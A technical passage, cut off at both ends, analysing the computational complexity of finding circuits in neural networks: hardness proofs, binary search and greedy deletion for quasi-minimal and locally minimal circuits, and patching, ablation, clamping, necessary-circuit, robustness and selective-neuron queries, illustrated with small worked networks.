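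To show that it can add a great deal of work, Adolfi and colleagues use a problem about logical formulas. The formula "*a*, or not *a*, or both *a* and *b*" is true whatever *a* and *b* are, and it stays true without its third term. The problem is to decide whether some k terms of an always-true formula are enough to keep it always true. Choosing the terms is the "there exists" part, and checking that they cover every combination of truth values is the "for every" part. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning it is among the hardest problems of that form.

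For each variable, the network for such a formula has an input neuron, a neuron for the variable itself and a neuron for its negation. Each term gets two neurons, which become active one after the other when the term is true. One extra neuron forces any faithful circuit to keep all the variable neurons, because if any are missing, the extra neuron is inactive on some input and the output drops to 0. The only choice is therefore which pairs of term neurons to keep. With |V| variables and T terms, the network has 3|V| + 2T + 2 neurons, and k terms are enough exactly when there is a faithful circuit of 3|V| + 2k + 2 neurons.

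The proof uses terms with three parts each, but shorter terms work the same way if the biases are adjusted. The formula above then gives a network of 14 neurons whose smallest globally faithful circuit has 12 neurons. A circuit that keeps only the term "*a*" has 10 neurons and gives the right output exactly when *a* is true.

So the global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and the local one is NP-complete, which Adolfi and colleagues describe as a formal separation between the two. Like the other hardness results, this separation is conditional. It holds only if NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different classes, which theorists widely believe but have not proved. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that the gap partly explains the interpretability illusions described earlier.

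The gap accounts for only part of these illusions. It explains why nobody should expect a fast search to guarantee global faithfulness. But an illusion can also arise because the test data left out some kind of input, and this would happen even if global circuits were easy to find.

### Minimal circuits without a size limit

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal circuit, which they call "minimal", is hard when the circuit must also stay within a size limit. They don't prove this for subset-minimal circuits of any size, which their summary of results marks with a question mark for both local and global queries.

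Asking whether there is a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons is the same as asking whether there is any faithful circuit of at most u neurons, because every faithful circuit contains a subset-minimal one that is no larger. In the CLIQUE network, no faithful circuit has fewer than u neurons, so every faithful circuit that has at most u neurons is subset-minimal.

Without the size limit, the search is easy in the same networks. Faithfulness is monotone in them, so deleting superfluous neurons one by one yields a subset-minimal circuit after at most one test per neuron. This holds for local queries on any network without negative weights, if the inputs are 0 or 1 and removing a neuron means setting its output to zero. The CLIQUE proof therefore cannot show that the search is hard without the limit. A hardness proof would need networks in which some neurons counteract others.

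Hadad and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any network, one pass of deletions reaches a subset-minimal circuit whenever faithfulness is monotone. Without monotonicity, they prove that there are infinitely many cases where this procedure and two related ones fail to reach one. Other fast procedures might still succeed, so their work leaves the general case open.

There is some reason to suspect that finding a subset-minimal circuit is hard. Adolfi and colleagues do not accept the whole network as an answer, so a search has to determine whether any smaller faithful circuit exists. In a monotone network, testing single deletions is enough. Without monotonicity, these tests can miss a smaller circuit, as happens with {v₁, v₂, v₃} in the XOR network. A larger network might require a search through pairs, triples and so on, and their number grows exponentially. A cleverer method might avoid that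 search, so this does not prove that the problem is hard.

Adolfi and colleagues classify counting subset-minimal circuits as hard even without a size limit, but this doesn't settle whether finding one is hard. Their proof uses minimal vertex covers. Counting these is #P-complete, but it is easy to find one by starting with all the vertices and dropping those that the cover doesn't need.

### Are trained networks easier?

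The networks in these proofs are artificial, and all their working weights are 1 or −1. The theorems above therefore don't rule out that circuits in trained networks are easy to find.

Adolfi and colleagues concede that redundancy or some other structure might make general-purpose search methods work well. Besides the defence of worst-case analysis described earlier, they cite theoretical evidence of an often underestimated limit on how well any heuristic can do on an intractable problem. They also argue that researchers should identify the helpful structure anyway, because they must know what it is to design algorithms that exploit it and come with guarantees.

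The first reply does not fully answer the objection. Limits of this kind concern a method's errors across all possible networks, and trained networks are a tiny fraction of those. A heuristic could fail on every artificial network in the proofs and still succeed on every network trained so far.

The stronger reply is the second, that a method may succeed often and still leave its users unable to tell when it has. Suppose a heuristic returns a circuit of 200 neurons in a trained network. Without knowing what makes the network an easy case, nobody can say whether the smallest circuit has 200 neurons or 40. Confirming that 200 is the minimum means ruling out every smaller circuit, which is a separate task from finding the 200-neuron circuit.

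Redundancy can also leave many alternative explanations, even among minimum circuits. For a graph of 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, and k = 3 again, the network has 212 neurons. Any three vertices give a minimum circuit of eight neurons, so finding one is trivial, but there are 1,140 such circuits.

The results also carry over to larger architectures to some extent. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues expect their findings to bear on searches for circuits made up of individual neurons in language, vision and audio models. The same reservation applies there. Adolfi and colleagues propose studying learned weights to find the features that separate easy cases from hard ones, as a basis for analysing average cases instead of worst cases. Such a study would either weaken or confirm the reservation.

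## Finding a circuit with one known breaking point

The idea of settling for one breaking point comes from neuroscience. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagined an experimenter who can silence any set of neurons in an animal and check whether it still performs a task, such as recognising an odour. He asked how many of these experiments it takes to identify the neurons that produce the behaviour. He had studied the same problem in a conference paper, *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits* (2018).

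Ramaswamy calls a sufficient circuit a degenerate circuit, because biologists describe a system as degenerate when different parts of it can do the same job. For instance, animals can perform certain learned movements without their motor cortex, so the rest of the brain is sufficient for those movements. He translates CLIQUE into a circuit of biological neurons to prove that finding a degenerate circuit of a given size is hard in the worst case.

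His paper states the result more strongly than the proof allows. It concludes that no method can always succeed with fewer than exponentially many experiments unless P = NP. But P ≠ NP rules out only methods that need a polynomial number of experiments. Ruling out methods that need a number between polynomial and exponential takes a stronger conjecture.

For a living animal the distinction hardly matters, because even one experiment per neuron is usually too many. Ramaswamy compared estimates of lifespan and neuron count for nine species, from the nematode worm to the elephant, and found that most have more neurons than there are seconds in their lifespan. In a brain with a hundred billion neurons, silencing each neuron once, at one per second, would take about 3,200 years.

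He therefore wanted a kind of circuit that an experimenter could find with far fewer experiments than there are neurons. He proposed the quasi-minimal degenerate circuit, which still produces the behaviour but stops producing it when the experimenter silences one particular neuron. About 37 experiments are enough for a hundred billion neurons, he calculated. He presented this as a heuristic, because the circuit may also contain neurons that play no part in the behaviour.

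### The problem for artificial networks

Ramaswamy suggested in passing that a similar barrier might exist for deep networks, and Adolfi and colleagues later studied that case in detail. They note that their notion of quasi-minimality resembles his. However, they consider his results on abstract biological networks too general to inform circuit discovery in artificial ones. Hadad and colleagues credit the notion to Adolfi and colleagues alone.

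The formal problem takes a multilayer perceptron M and an input x. The task is to return a circuit C and a neuron v in C such that

C(x) = M(x), but (C without v)(x) ≠ M(x).

The problem sets no limit on the size of C. It also extends to a list of inputs if "unfaithful" means wrong on at least one of them.

### The binary search

The method is a version of binary search, the procedure for finding a name in a sorted list by repeatedly opening it at the middle. For a network of n neurons, it works as follows:

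1. Put the neurons in any order. Let S₀ be the whole network, S₁ the network without the first neuron, S₂ the network without the first two, and so on down to Sₙ, which is empty.
2. Label S₀ faithful and Sₙ unfaithful. Set *low* to 0 and *high* to n.
3. Test the set halfway between them, rounding down if necessary.
4. If that set is faithful, move *low* to its position. If it is unfaithful, move *high* there instead.
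5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until *high* is *low* + 1. Return the set at *low* as the circuit and the neuron at position *high* in the order as the breaking point.

This works because, at every stage, the set at *low* is faithful and the set at *high* is unfaithful. This is true at the start, and step 4 keeps it true because each marker only moves to a set with the matching label. The tested position always lies strictly between the markers, so the gap keeps shrinking until the two sets are neighbours. Neighbouring sets differ by exactly one neuron, so the set at *low* is a faithful circuit that becomes unfaithful when that neuron is removed.

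Each test roughly halves the gap, so the search takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up. Adolfi and colleagues put the total work at roughly n log n steps, counting one run of the network as about n steps. A run also has to process every connection. A densely connected network can have on the order of n² connections, but the total work is still polynomial.

The proof does not assume that faithfulness is monotone. A row of labels that begins with "faithful" and ends with "unfaithful" must change from one to the other somewhere, however often it switches back in between. The XOR network from earlier shows this. Removing its components in the order v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₁, v₆ gives these sets:

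| Set | Components left | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆ | x₂ | Faithful |
| S₁ | v₁, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Unfaithful |
| S₂ | v₁, v₄, v₅, v₆ | x₂ | Faithful |
| S₃ | v₁, v₅, v₆ | x₁ | Unfaithful |
| S₄ | v₁, v₆ | x₂ | Faithful |
| S₅ | v₆ | 0 | Unfaithful |
| S₆ | None | 0 | Unfaithful |

The search tests S₃ and then S₁, finds both unfaithful, and returns the whole network with v₂ as its breaking point. This answer is correct, but so is the two-component circuit S₄ with v₁ as its breaking point, which the search never tested. When faithfulness is not monotone, binary search finds one of the places where the labels change, possibly the one that leaves the largest circuit.

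### The ten-neuron network again

The clique network for the triangle 1, 2, 3 with an extra edge from 3 to 4 outputs 1 when at least three of its edge neurons are active. Its input and output neurons have to stay, which leaves eight neurons to remove. Suppose the order is vertex 4, edge 1–2, vertex 1, edge 3–4, and then the other four. The search takes three tests:

| Test | Neurons missing | Edges still active | Total at the output | Result |
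|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertex 4, edge 1–2, vertex 1, edge 3–4 | 2–3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Unfaithful |
| 2 | Vertex 4, edge 1–2 | 1–3, 2–3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | Unfaithful |
| 3 | Vertex 4 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Faithful |

The search returns the nine-neuron circuit without vertex 4, and edge 1–2 as the breaking point. This circuit still contains the neuron for edge 3–4, which can never become active without vertex 4. Deleting that neuron would give the minimum circuit of eight neurons, but the search stops without finding that smaller circuit.

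The breaking point of this circuit is not a breaking point of the network. If edge 1–2 is missing from the full network, the star formed by edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 remains active, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output stays at 1. Edge 1–2 became indispensable only when the search removed vertex 4, which disabled one of the alternatives.

Adolfi and colleagues correctly state that removing the breaking point is guaranteed to break the behaviour *of the circuit*. A researcher who wants to switch off the behaviour in the full network needs to test the removal there separately. In this example, vertices 1, 2 and 3 would pass such a test, because removing any one of them leaves at most two active edges.

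### Answers that explain nothing

The definition allows a much easier solution than the binary search if the output neuron counts as removable. Suppose the network outputs 1. Removing the output neuron sets the output to 0, so the whole network is a quasi-minimal circuit with its output neuron as the breaking point. This solution requires no tests and explains nothing about the behaviour.

In the proof for the binary search, Adolfi and colleagues remove all the neurons, including the output neuron. But in their proofs about the smallest sufficient circuit, the input and output neurons must stay. Requiring this for both problems would exclude the trivial answer.

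Removing every neuron also doesn't guarantee an unfaithful circuit when the network outputs 0, because an empty circuit that outputs 0 is then faithful. On input 0, every circuit in the ten-neuron network outputs 0, so no circuit has a breaking point and the problem has no solution. Treating an empty circuit as having no output, so that it never matches the network, would make the output neuron a breaking point of every faithful circuit, and the trivial answer would always be available.

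Hadad and colleagues assume that the empty circuit is unfaithful, which rules out such cases. When some neurons must stay, the equivalent is to check the smallest permitted circuit before starting, which takes one extra test. If that circuit is faithful, it already reproduces the output with none of the removable neurons, so no search is needed.

Even if the search always keeps the output neuron, it can return a trivial answer when another neuron is essential to the whole network. For example, if vertex 3 comes first in the order for the ten-neuron network, every later set is unfaithful and the search returns all ten neurons.

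The result can be much larger than necessary in bigger networks too. Hadad and colleagues use the network described earlier, in which one unit passes on x and the other units cancel out in pairs. With a thousand pairs and the output unit, it has 2,002 components. They order the components so that one member of every pair comes first, then the unit that passes on x, then the other members. The binary search finds ten sets in a row unfaithful and returns the entire network, although the unit that passes on x and the output unit would have been enough.

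### What a better order can do

Since any order of removal works, a researcher can choose one that makes a small circuit more likely. Ramaswamy suggests using the neurons' firing rates, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates how much the output would fall if that activation were zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron. A sensible order is to remove the neurons with the smallest estimated effects first. If many of them really are unimportant, the search can remove many neurons before the circuit stops being faithful.

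In the ten-neuron network, the estimates use the output neuron's total before the step function, because the step function's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every edge neuron has an estimated effect of 1. A vertex neuron's estimated effect equals its number of edges, which is 1 for vertex 4, 2 for vertices 1 and 2, and 3 for vertex 3. These estimates are exact for single removals, and the three indispensable vertices come last when neurons are ranked from smallest to largest estimated effect.

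However, the two useless neurons, vertex 4 and edge 3–4, have the same estimated effect as the three edges of the triangle, which is 1. The search reaches the eight-neuron circuit only if the two useless neurons come first, and with ties broken at random, the chance of this is 1 in 10. Otherwise it returns nine neurons. The gradient order never returns the whole network here, whereas a completely random order does so in 3 cases out of 8 and returns eight neurons in 1 case out of 28.

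Redundancy can make gradient estimates misleading. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* both output 1, and the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). The ReLU's input is −1, so small changes in *a* or *b* have no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

Now suppose these two are part of a network of 1,000 neurons, the other 998 have small but non-zero estimated effects, and faithfulness is monotone. The gradient order puts *a* and *b* first. The search can remove only one of them, so it returns a circuit of 999 neurons even if 900 of the others are superfluous. This happens because each estimate describes the removal of one neuron from the intact network, while the binary search removes neurons in groups.

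No ordering rule that runs in polynomial time can always lead to the smallest circuit unless P = NP. If one did, the whole search would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. A good order can still help on a particular network, but the search is only guaranteed to find a faithful circuit with one known breaking point.

### Deleting neurons one at a time

Greedy deletion is slower but avoids the trouble with *a* and *b*. It goes through the neurons in order, tests the current circuit without each one, and deletes the neuron only if the circuit stays faithful. One pass through a network of n neurons takes n tests. In the example with 1,000 neurons, a pass would delete *a*, keep *b*, and then delete superfluous neurons among the other 998.

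The binary search cannot skip a neuron in this way. Each set in its row lacks *all* the neurons up to some point in the order, so one indispensable neuron near the beginning keeps everything after it in the circuit. The difference shows up even in the ten-neuron network:

| Method | 8 neurons | 9 neurons | 10 neurons | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, random order | 3.6% | 58.9% | 37.5% | 3 |
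| Binary search, gradient order | 10% | 90% | 0% | 3 |
| Greedy pass, random order | 40% | 60% | 0% | 8 |

The percentages are the chances of ending with a circuit of each size. A greedy pass finds the minimum circuit whenever it tries vertex 4 or edge 3–4 before any edge of the triangle, which happens 40% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues prove only that a greedy pass "visits" a quasi-minimal circuit. The first time the pass keeps a neuron, that neuron is a breaking point of the current circuit. But later deletions can change this, so the circuit the pass returns may have no breaking point.

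A network with three removable neurons is enough to show how. Let *a*, *b* and *c* all output 1 on the input of interest, and let the output neuron compute *a* + *b* − *c* − 1 and output 1 if the total is at least 0. The full network has a total of 0 and outputs 1. A greedy pass in the order *a*, *b*, *c* goes as follows:

- Without *a* the total is −1, so *a* stays.
- Without *b* the total is also −1, so *b* stays.
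- Without *c* the total is 1, so the pass deletes *c*.

The pass returns {*a*, *b*}. Now that *c* no longer counteracts them, either neuron is enough on its own. Each is therefore superfluous while the other remains, and the circuit is not even quasi-minimal. The tests on *a* and *b* were correct when they were run, but deleting *c* changed what their results would be.

Repeating the passes solves this. Hadad and colleagues' exhaustive version goes through the remaining neurons again and again, and stops only after a complete pass without a deletion. Every neuron left at that point has just failed the test for removal from the final circuit, so each one is a breaking point and the circuit is locally minimal. In the example, the second pass deletes *a* and keeps *b*, and the third pass confirms that *b* has to stay. The three methods give three different answers for the same network and the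 same order:

| Method | Circuit returned | Breaking points in it | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* and *b* | 1 |
| One greedy pass | *a*, *b* | None | 3 |
| Repeated passes | *b* | *b* | 6 |

When faithfulness is monotone, the first pass is enough, because later deletions then cannot make an earlier test out of date.

### The number of tests

The worst case for repeated passes is one deletion per pass. The passes then take n, n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 1 tests, which adds up to n(n + 1)/2. The example with three neurons reaches this limit, since 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For a network of 100,000 neurons, the three methods compare as follows:

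| Method | Tests at most | For n = 100,000 | At 1,000 tests per second | At one test per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | log₂ n, rounded up | 17 | 0.02 seconds | 17 minutes |
| One greedy pass | n | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 69 days |
| Repeated passes | n(n + 1)/2 | About 5 billion | 58 days | About 9,500 years |

The last row is a worst case. If the second pass deletes nothing, the method stops after fewer than 200,000 tests.

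Only the first row is realistic for an animal, which is why Ramaswamy looked for a method that needs so few experiments. But a researcher can copy an artificial network, run it thousands of times and always start from the same state. For a local query, one test means running the circuit on each of the given inputs, so 100,000 tests may be feasible.

### Every neuron a breaking point

Together, the two papers imply that a *locally minimal* circuit can be found in polynomial time for local queries, a result missing from Adolfi and colleagues' table of complexity results. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeated passes always end with a locally minimal circuit after at most n(n + 1)/2 tests. With a fixed list of inputs, each test takes polynomial time, so the whole search does too.

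Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a circuit with one known breaking point is tractable, and they leave open the difficulty of finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size. They don't cover local minimality, which lies between the two and is also tractable. For local queries, a researcher can therefore require local minimality instead of accepting a single breaking point, and the problem remains tractable.

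A locally minimal circuit may still contain a smaller faithful one, as {v₁, v₂, v₃} does in the XOR network, so this leaves the question about subset-minimal circuits open.

When faithfulness is monotone, the binary search can also serve as one step in a faster route to a subset-minimal circuit. This too is a derivation from the results above, and it works in rounds:

1. Run the binary search. By monotonicity, the breaking point it finds belongs to every faithful circuit inside the one it returns, so put that neuron on a list of neurons to keep.
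2. Test the listed neurons by themselves. If they form a faithful circuit, stop.
3. Otherwise, run the binary search again within the current circuit, removing only neurons that are not on the list. Its starting labels are correct, because the current circuit is faithful and the list by itself is not. Add the new breaking point to the list and return to step 2.

The final list is faithful, and no faithful circuit inside it can omit any of its neurons, so it is subset-minimal. Each round adds one neuron and takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up, plus one to check the list. For a circuit of 200 neurons in a network of 100,000, this comes to 200 × 18 = 3,600 tests, compared with 100,000 for a greedy pass. In the ten-neuron network, where most neurons end up in the circuit, a greedy pass takes fewer tests.

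The plain binary search keeps its advantage when a single test takes a lot of computation. A global query takes the same number of tests as a local one, but each test must cover every possible input. With 30 binary inputs and no shortcut to running them all, the binary search's 17 tests on a network of 100,000 neurons would need up to 18 billion runs, and a greedy pass would need more than 100 trillion. Hadad and colleagues, whose tests are formal proofs over continuous ranges of inputs, found that the binary search was faster than greedy deletion but produced larger circuits.

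## Which other questions about circuits stay feasible

The binary search works on any sequence of sets in which the first and last get different results on a yes/no test, so it can do more than find sufficient circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also apply it to patching, where it again makes an intractable query tractable. They give no relaxed version of their queries about removing neurons or holding them at fixed values, but some of those queries have one too.

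### Patching

A patching query identifies neurons that can switch the network's output on one input to its output on another, which is useful for steering or editing a model. The network runs on an input x, but some hidden neurons take the activations they have on a different input y, and later neurons respond to the patched values. Given a network M, an input y, a list X of other inputs and a limit k, the bounded problem is to find at most k hidden neurons such that patching them from y makes the output M(y) for every x in X. The output neuron is excluded because patching it alone would always work.

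This problem is NP-complete. The proof starts from dominating set, the problem of choosing at most k vertices of a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. For each vertex, the network has an input neuron and three hidden neurons:

- a copy neuron, which repeats the input;
- an AND neuron, which outputs 1 only if the copies for the vertex and all its neighbours output 1;
- a NOT neuron, which reverses the AND neuron.

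The output neuron gives 1 only if every NOT neuron does. The network outputs 0 on the all-ones input x, where every AND neuron outputs 1, and outputs 1 on the all-zeros input y. Patching a copy from y sets it to 0, which switches off the AND neurons of that vertex and its neighbours. Patching an AND or NOT neuron sets only one vertex's NOT neuron to 1, and patching that vertex's copy would also do this. So k patches are enough to change the output from 0 to 1 exactly when the graph has a dominating set of k vertices.

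The graph used earlier has a triangle 1, 2, 3 and an extra edge from 3 to 4, so vertex 3 is a neighbour of all the others. The network has 17 neurons, and patching only the copy for vertex 3 changes its output from 0 to 1.

The problem stays hard when the network is shallow and k is small. Adolfi and colleagues also show that no fast method can guarantee a patch within any constant factor of the smallest size, unless FPT = W[1]. The same is true for ablation, clamping and necessary circuits. For sufficient circuits, they rule out only methods that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size.

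A global patch has to work for every x. The published proof that finding one is NP-hard changes the network so that the copies always output 1, but they then output 1 on y as well, so patching from y has no effect. The change is unnecessary. In the original network, replacing ones in x with zeros can only switch AND neurons off, so a patch that works on the all-ones input works on every input.

### Patching with one known breaking point

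The quasi-minimal version drops the limit k. The task is to find a set C of neurons and a neuron v in C such that patching C gives M(y) for every x in X, but patching C without v gives a different output for at least one x. Binary search works here too, but it adds neurons to a patch instead of removing them from a circuit. Let Pᵢ be the set of the first i hidden neurons, in any fixed order, so that P₀ is empty and Pₙ contains them all. A set is a success if patching it gives M(y) for every x in X, and a failure otherwise. The search starts with P₀ as a failure and Pₙ as a success, and ends when it finds a failure Pᵢ₋₁ followed by a success Pᵢ. It returns Pᵢ as C and the i-th neuron as v.

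Pₙ always succeeds, because the output neuron then receives exactly what it receives on y. P₀ fails only if M(x) ≠ M(y) for at least one x in X, which the published proof assumes. If X contains only y, for instance, patching never changes anything and the problem has no solution. Running the unpatched network once on each x in X checks this condition. It will usually hold, since there is little reason to patch a network that already gives the target output on every x in X.

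Suppose a researcher patches only the four copies in the 17-neuron network, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, with the all-ones input as the only x:

| Copies patched | Vertices whose AND neuron still outputs 1 | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | Failure, known in advance |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 0 | Failure, first test |
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 1 | Success, second test |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 1 | Success, known in advance |

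The search returns copies 1, 2 and 3, with copy 3 as the breaking point. Copies 1 and 2 are unnecessary. If copy 3 had come first in the order, the search would have returned only that copy.

A researcher can again ask for more than one breaking point. Hadad and colleagues' proof that repeated passes end with a locally minimal circuit works for any yes/no test on sets, so it also covers patching. A pass that starts with all four copies patched unpatches 1 and 2, keeps 3 patched and unpatches 4, which leaves the smallest possible patch. In general, the final patch may be larger than the smallest one, but every neuron in it is a breaking point.

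### Ablation and clamping

An ablation query identifies a set of neurons whose removal from the full network changes its output. Removing a minimal sufficient circuit is not guaranteed to do this. The bounded local problem is to find at most u neurons, excluding the output neuron, whose removal changes the output on a given input x.

The problem is NP-complete. The proof modifies the clique network so that every vertex neuron starts switched off. Each vertex neuron receives 1 from one neuron and −2 from another, its suppressor, so its total is −1 and it outputs 0. Removing the suppressor switches the vertex neuron on. The network initially outputs 0, and it outputs 1 only when k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active. Getting it to output 1 with k removals requires removing the suppressors of k vertices that form a clique.

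For the triangle graph and k = 3, this network has 18 neurons. Removing the suppressors of vertices 1, 2 and 3 together changes the output, but removing any other set of three or fewer neurons does not. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Testing every set up to a given size is feasible only when that size is very small, because a network of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million sets of three and 8 trillion sets of five.

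Clamping holds neurons at a chosen value, and a clamping query finds which neurons can change the output when held there. The bounded local version is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, the vertex neurons have a bias that keeps them at 0, and clamping k of them to 1 activates k(k−1)/2 edge neurons only if the vertices form a clique. The argument requires k to be at least 4, because with k = 3, clamping any three edge neurons to 1 has the same effect as a triangle. From k = 4 on, clamping the edge neurons directly takes more than k clamps (six when k = 4). CLIQUE is still NP-complete with this restriction, so the result holds.

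Adolfi and colleagues list no quasi-minimal version of the ablation or clamping problem, but the binary search for a sufficient circuit also finds a quasi-minimal ablation set. When the search stops, it has found a set R that can be removed without changing the output and a breaking point v that changes the output when removed along with R. R and v together are therefore an ablation set, and putting v back restores the original output. Repeated passes can then put back other neurons whenever the output stays changed, until every neuron left in the set is needed for the change. The same procedure works for clamping if neurons are clamped instead of removed.

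Both procedures need a starting set whose removal is known to change the output. In the 18-neuron network, the set of all neurons except the input and output does not qualify, because the output stays at 0 when they are removed. Removing only the four suppressors changes the output, because all four edge neurons become active. Putting back the suppressor of vertex 4 leaves the output changed, but putting back any of the other three returns it to 0. The procedure therefore ends with those three, which form the smallest ablation set.

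Ablating a set found this way is certain to switch off the behaviour in the full network, at least on the inputs tested, whereas ablating a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit may not. But the set may contain most of the network, and removing that much would probably destroy other behaviours too.

### Necessary circuits

A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit in the network, so removing it disables them all. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits informally as the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour have in common, which is a stronger condition. No component of the XOR network belongs to every faithful circuit, but the network does have necessary circuits. Each must include v₁, because {v₁} is faithful by itself. It must also include at least one neuron from each of the pairs {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and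 {v₃, v₅}, so it needs either both v₂ and v₃ or both v₄ and v₅. The smallest necessary circuits are therefore {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}.

The input and output neurons have to be excluded here as well. Every sufficient circuit contains them, so if they were allowed, the output neuron alone would be a necessary circuit.

Finding a necessary circuit of at most k neurons is NP-hard, for both local and global queries. The proof uses hitting set, the problem of choosing at most k elements so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. The network has a neuron for each element and a neuron for each set. A set neuron becomes active when all of the set's elements are present, and one active set neuron makes the network output 1. Each set therefore gives a sufficient circuit, and a necessary circuit must contain at least one neuron from each of these circuits.

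Changing the output bias of the ten-neuron clique network from −2 to 0 makes it an example, since a single active edge is then enough. The sets are the four edges, and the smallest necessary circuits made of vertex neurons are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. In general, the problem stays hard even when the depth, the weights, the numbers of input and output neurons, and the size of the necessary circuit are all small.

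Checking that a proposed circuit S is necessary may be difficult in itself, because it means ruling out every sufficient circuit that avoids S. The question of whether a necessary circuit exists has the form "there is a set S such that for every sufficient circuit …", which places it in Σ₂ᵖ. Its exact difficulty is unknown, but Adolfi and colleagues expect no tractable version without substantial restrictions.

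Monotone faithfulness is one restriction that helps. Any necessary circuit S is also an ablation set, because the network without S contains none of S and so cannot be sufficient. But an ablation set need not be necessary. Removing v₂ from the XOR network makes it unfaithful, yet {v₁} is faithful without v₂. When faithfulness is monotone and the network without S is unfaithful, every circuit inside it is also unfaithful, so S must share a neuron with every sufficient circuit. One test is then enough to check whether a candidate is necessary. A further n tests, each removing one neuron from the full network, identify every neuron that all sufficient circuits share. Finding the smallest necessary circuit remains hard, because the networks in the proof are themselves monotone.

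### Robustness

A robustness query checks how many neurons in some part of the network can fail without affecting the output. A network is k-robust relative to a set H, for an input x, if removing any k or fewer neurons of H leaves the output on x unchanged. Deciding whether a network is k-robust is coNP-complete. One set of at most k neurons in H whose removal changes the output is a short proof that the network is not k-robust, but a proof that it is k-robust has to rule out every such set.

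If the smallest ablation set inside H has k neurons, the network's maximum robustness is k − 1. Ablating any k − 1 or fewer neurons in H leaves the output unchanged, so the network is (k − 1)-robust. Ablating the k neurons in the smallest ablation set changes the output, so the network is not k-robust. If H contains no ablation set, the maximum robustness is the size of H. A method that quickly computes the maximum robustness would therefore also quickly give the size of the smallest ablation set, and vice versa.

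The ten-neuron network with k = 3, which needs three active edges, shows how much the answer depends on H:

| H | Smallest ablation set inside H | Maximum robustness |
|---|---|---|
| All four vertex neurons | One neuron, such as vertex 1 | 0 |
| All four edge neurons | Any two | 1 |
| Vertex 4 and edge 3–4 | None | 2 |

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H. An algorithm can remove each subset of H and run the network each time, which takes at most 2^|H| runs. If H has 20 neurons, this is about a million runs, even if the rest of the network has a billion neurons. A small k reduces the number of runs further. With 100 neurons in H and k = 3, there are 166,750 non-empty subsets of at most three neurons to test.

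When a discovery method leaves a small group of neurons out of a circuit, it is practical to check whether the network is robust to changes in them, because the group has few enough subsets to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues connect this check to research on cases where a neuron outside the circuit still affects the behaviour. If H contains everything outside a circuit C and the network is |H|-robust, then C is faithful and remains so whatever is added to it. An ordinary faithfulness test checks only C itself. For a small circuit in a large network, however, H is nearly the whole network, and testing all its subsets is infeasible.

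Global robustness requires the output to stay the same on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking it is coNP-hard and leave its exact class open. The problem is also in coNP, because a "no" answer has a short proof, consisting of a set of neurons and one input on which removing them changes the output. It is therefore coNP-complete as well.

Their discussion also describes the problem as fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H for global queries, but the proof requires the number of input neurons to be small as well. That condition is necessary unless P = NP. Let a network compute a logical formula φ on binary inputs, with one neuron that carries the value of φ to the output neuron. Removing this neuron makes the output 0 for every input, so the output is unchanged everywhere exactly when φ is never true. Deciding global robustness therefore means deciding whether a formula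 can be true, even if H contains a single neuron.

### Neurons selective for a concept

Gnostic neurons show where a network responds to a particular concept. Neuroscientists have also called them grandmother neurons, after the idea of a single cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The query takes a list X of inputs that contain the concept, a list Y of inputs that don't, an activation threshold t and a number k. The task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is t or more on every input in X and below t on every input in Y.

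This takes polynomial time, because each neuron passes or fails independently of the others. The algorithm runs the network once on every input, compares each activation with the threshold and counts the neurons that pass. With 1,000 inputs in each list and 100,000 neurons, it needs 2,000 runs and 200 million comparisons.

The answer is exact but gives little information about how the neurons affect the output. In the two-neuron network that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, neuron *a* is perfectly selective for x₁ = 1, but removing it does not change the output when both inputs are 1. Adolfi and colleagues note that a user can also require each neuron to affect the behaviour when silenced or activated, and that the query stays tractable with this extra check. The query would find nothing if the network represented a concept by a combination of activations across many neurons, because no neuron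 would pass the threshold test by itself.

### Why global quasi-minimality is still open

The binary search for a global quasi-minimal circuit needs as few tests as the local one, but each test is a coNP question because it has to cover every input. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of this query, and of global quasi-minimal patching, as unknown. But in their discussion they make the stronger claim that global coverage is out of reach for algorithms of this kind.

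The small number of tests limits how hard the problem can be. A satisfiability solver can carry out each test by looking for an input on which the circuit and the network disagree. For 100,000 neurons, 17 calls to a solver would be enough, though each call could take exponential time. Theorists do not expect a similar method for finding the smallest global circuit, since that problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

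The search is provably hard if the user can declare parts of the network off limits. Suppose part of a network computes a formula φ, and two further neurons, *p* and *q*, always output 1. The output neuron computes *p* + *q* − φ(x) and gives 1 if the total is positive. Only *p* and *q* are removable:

| Neurons kept | Total | Output |
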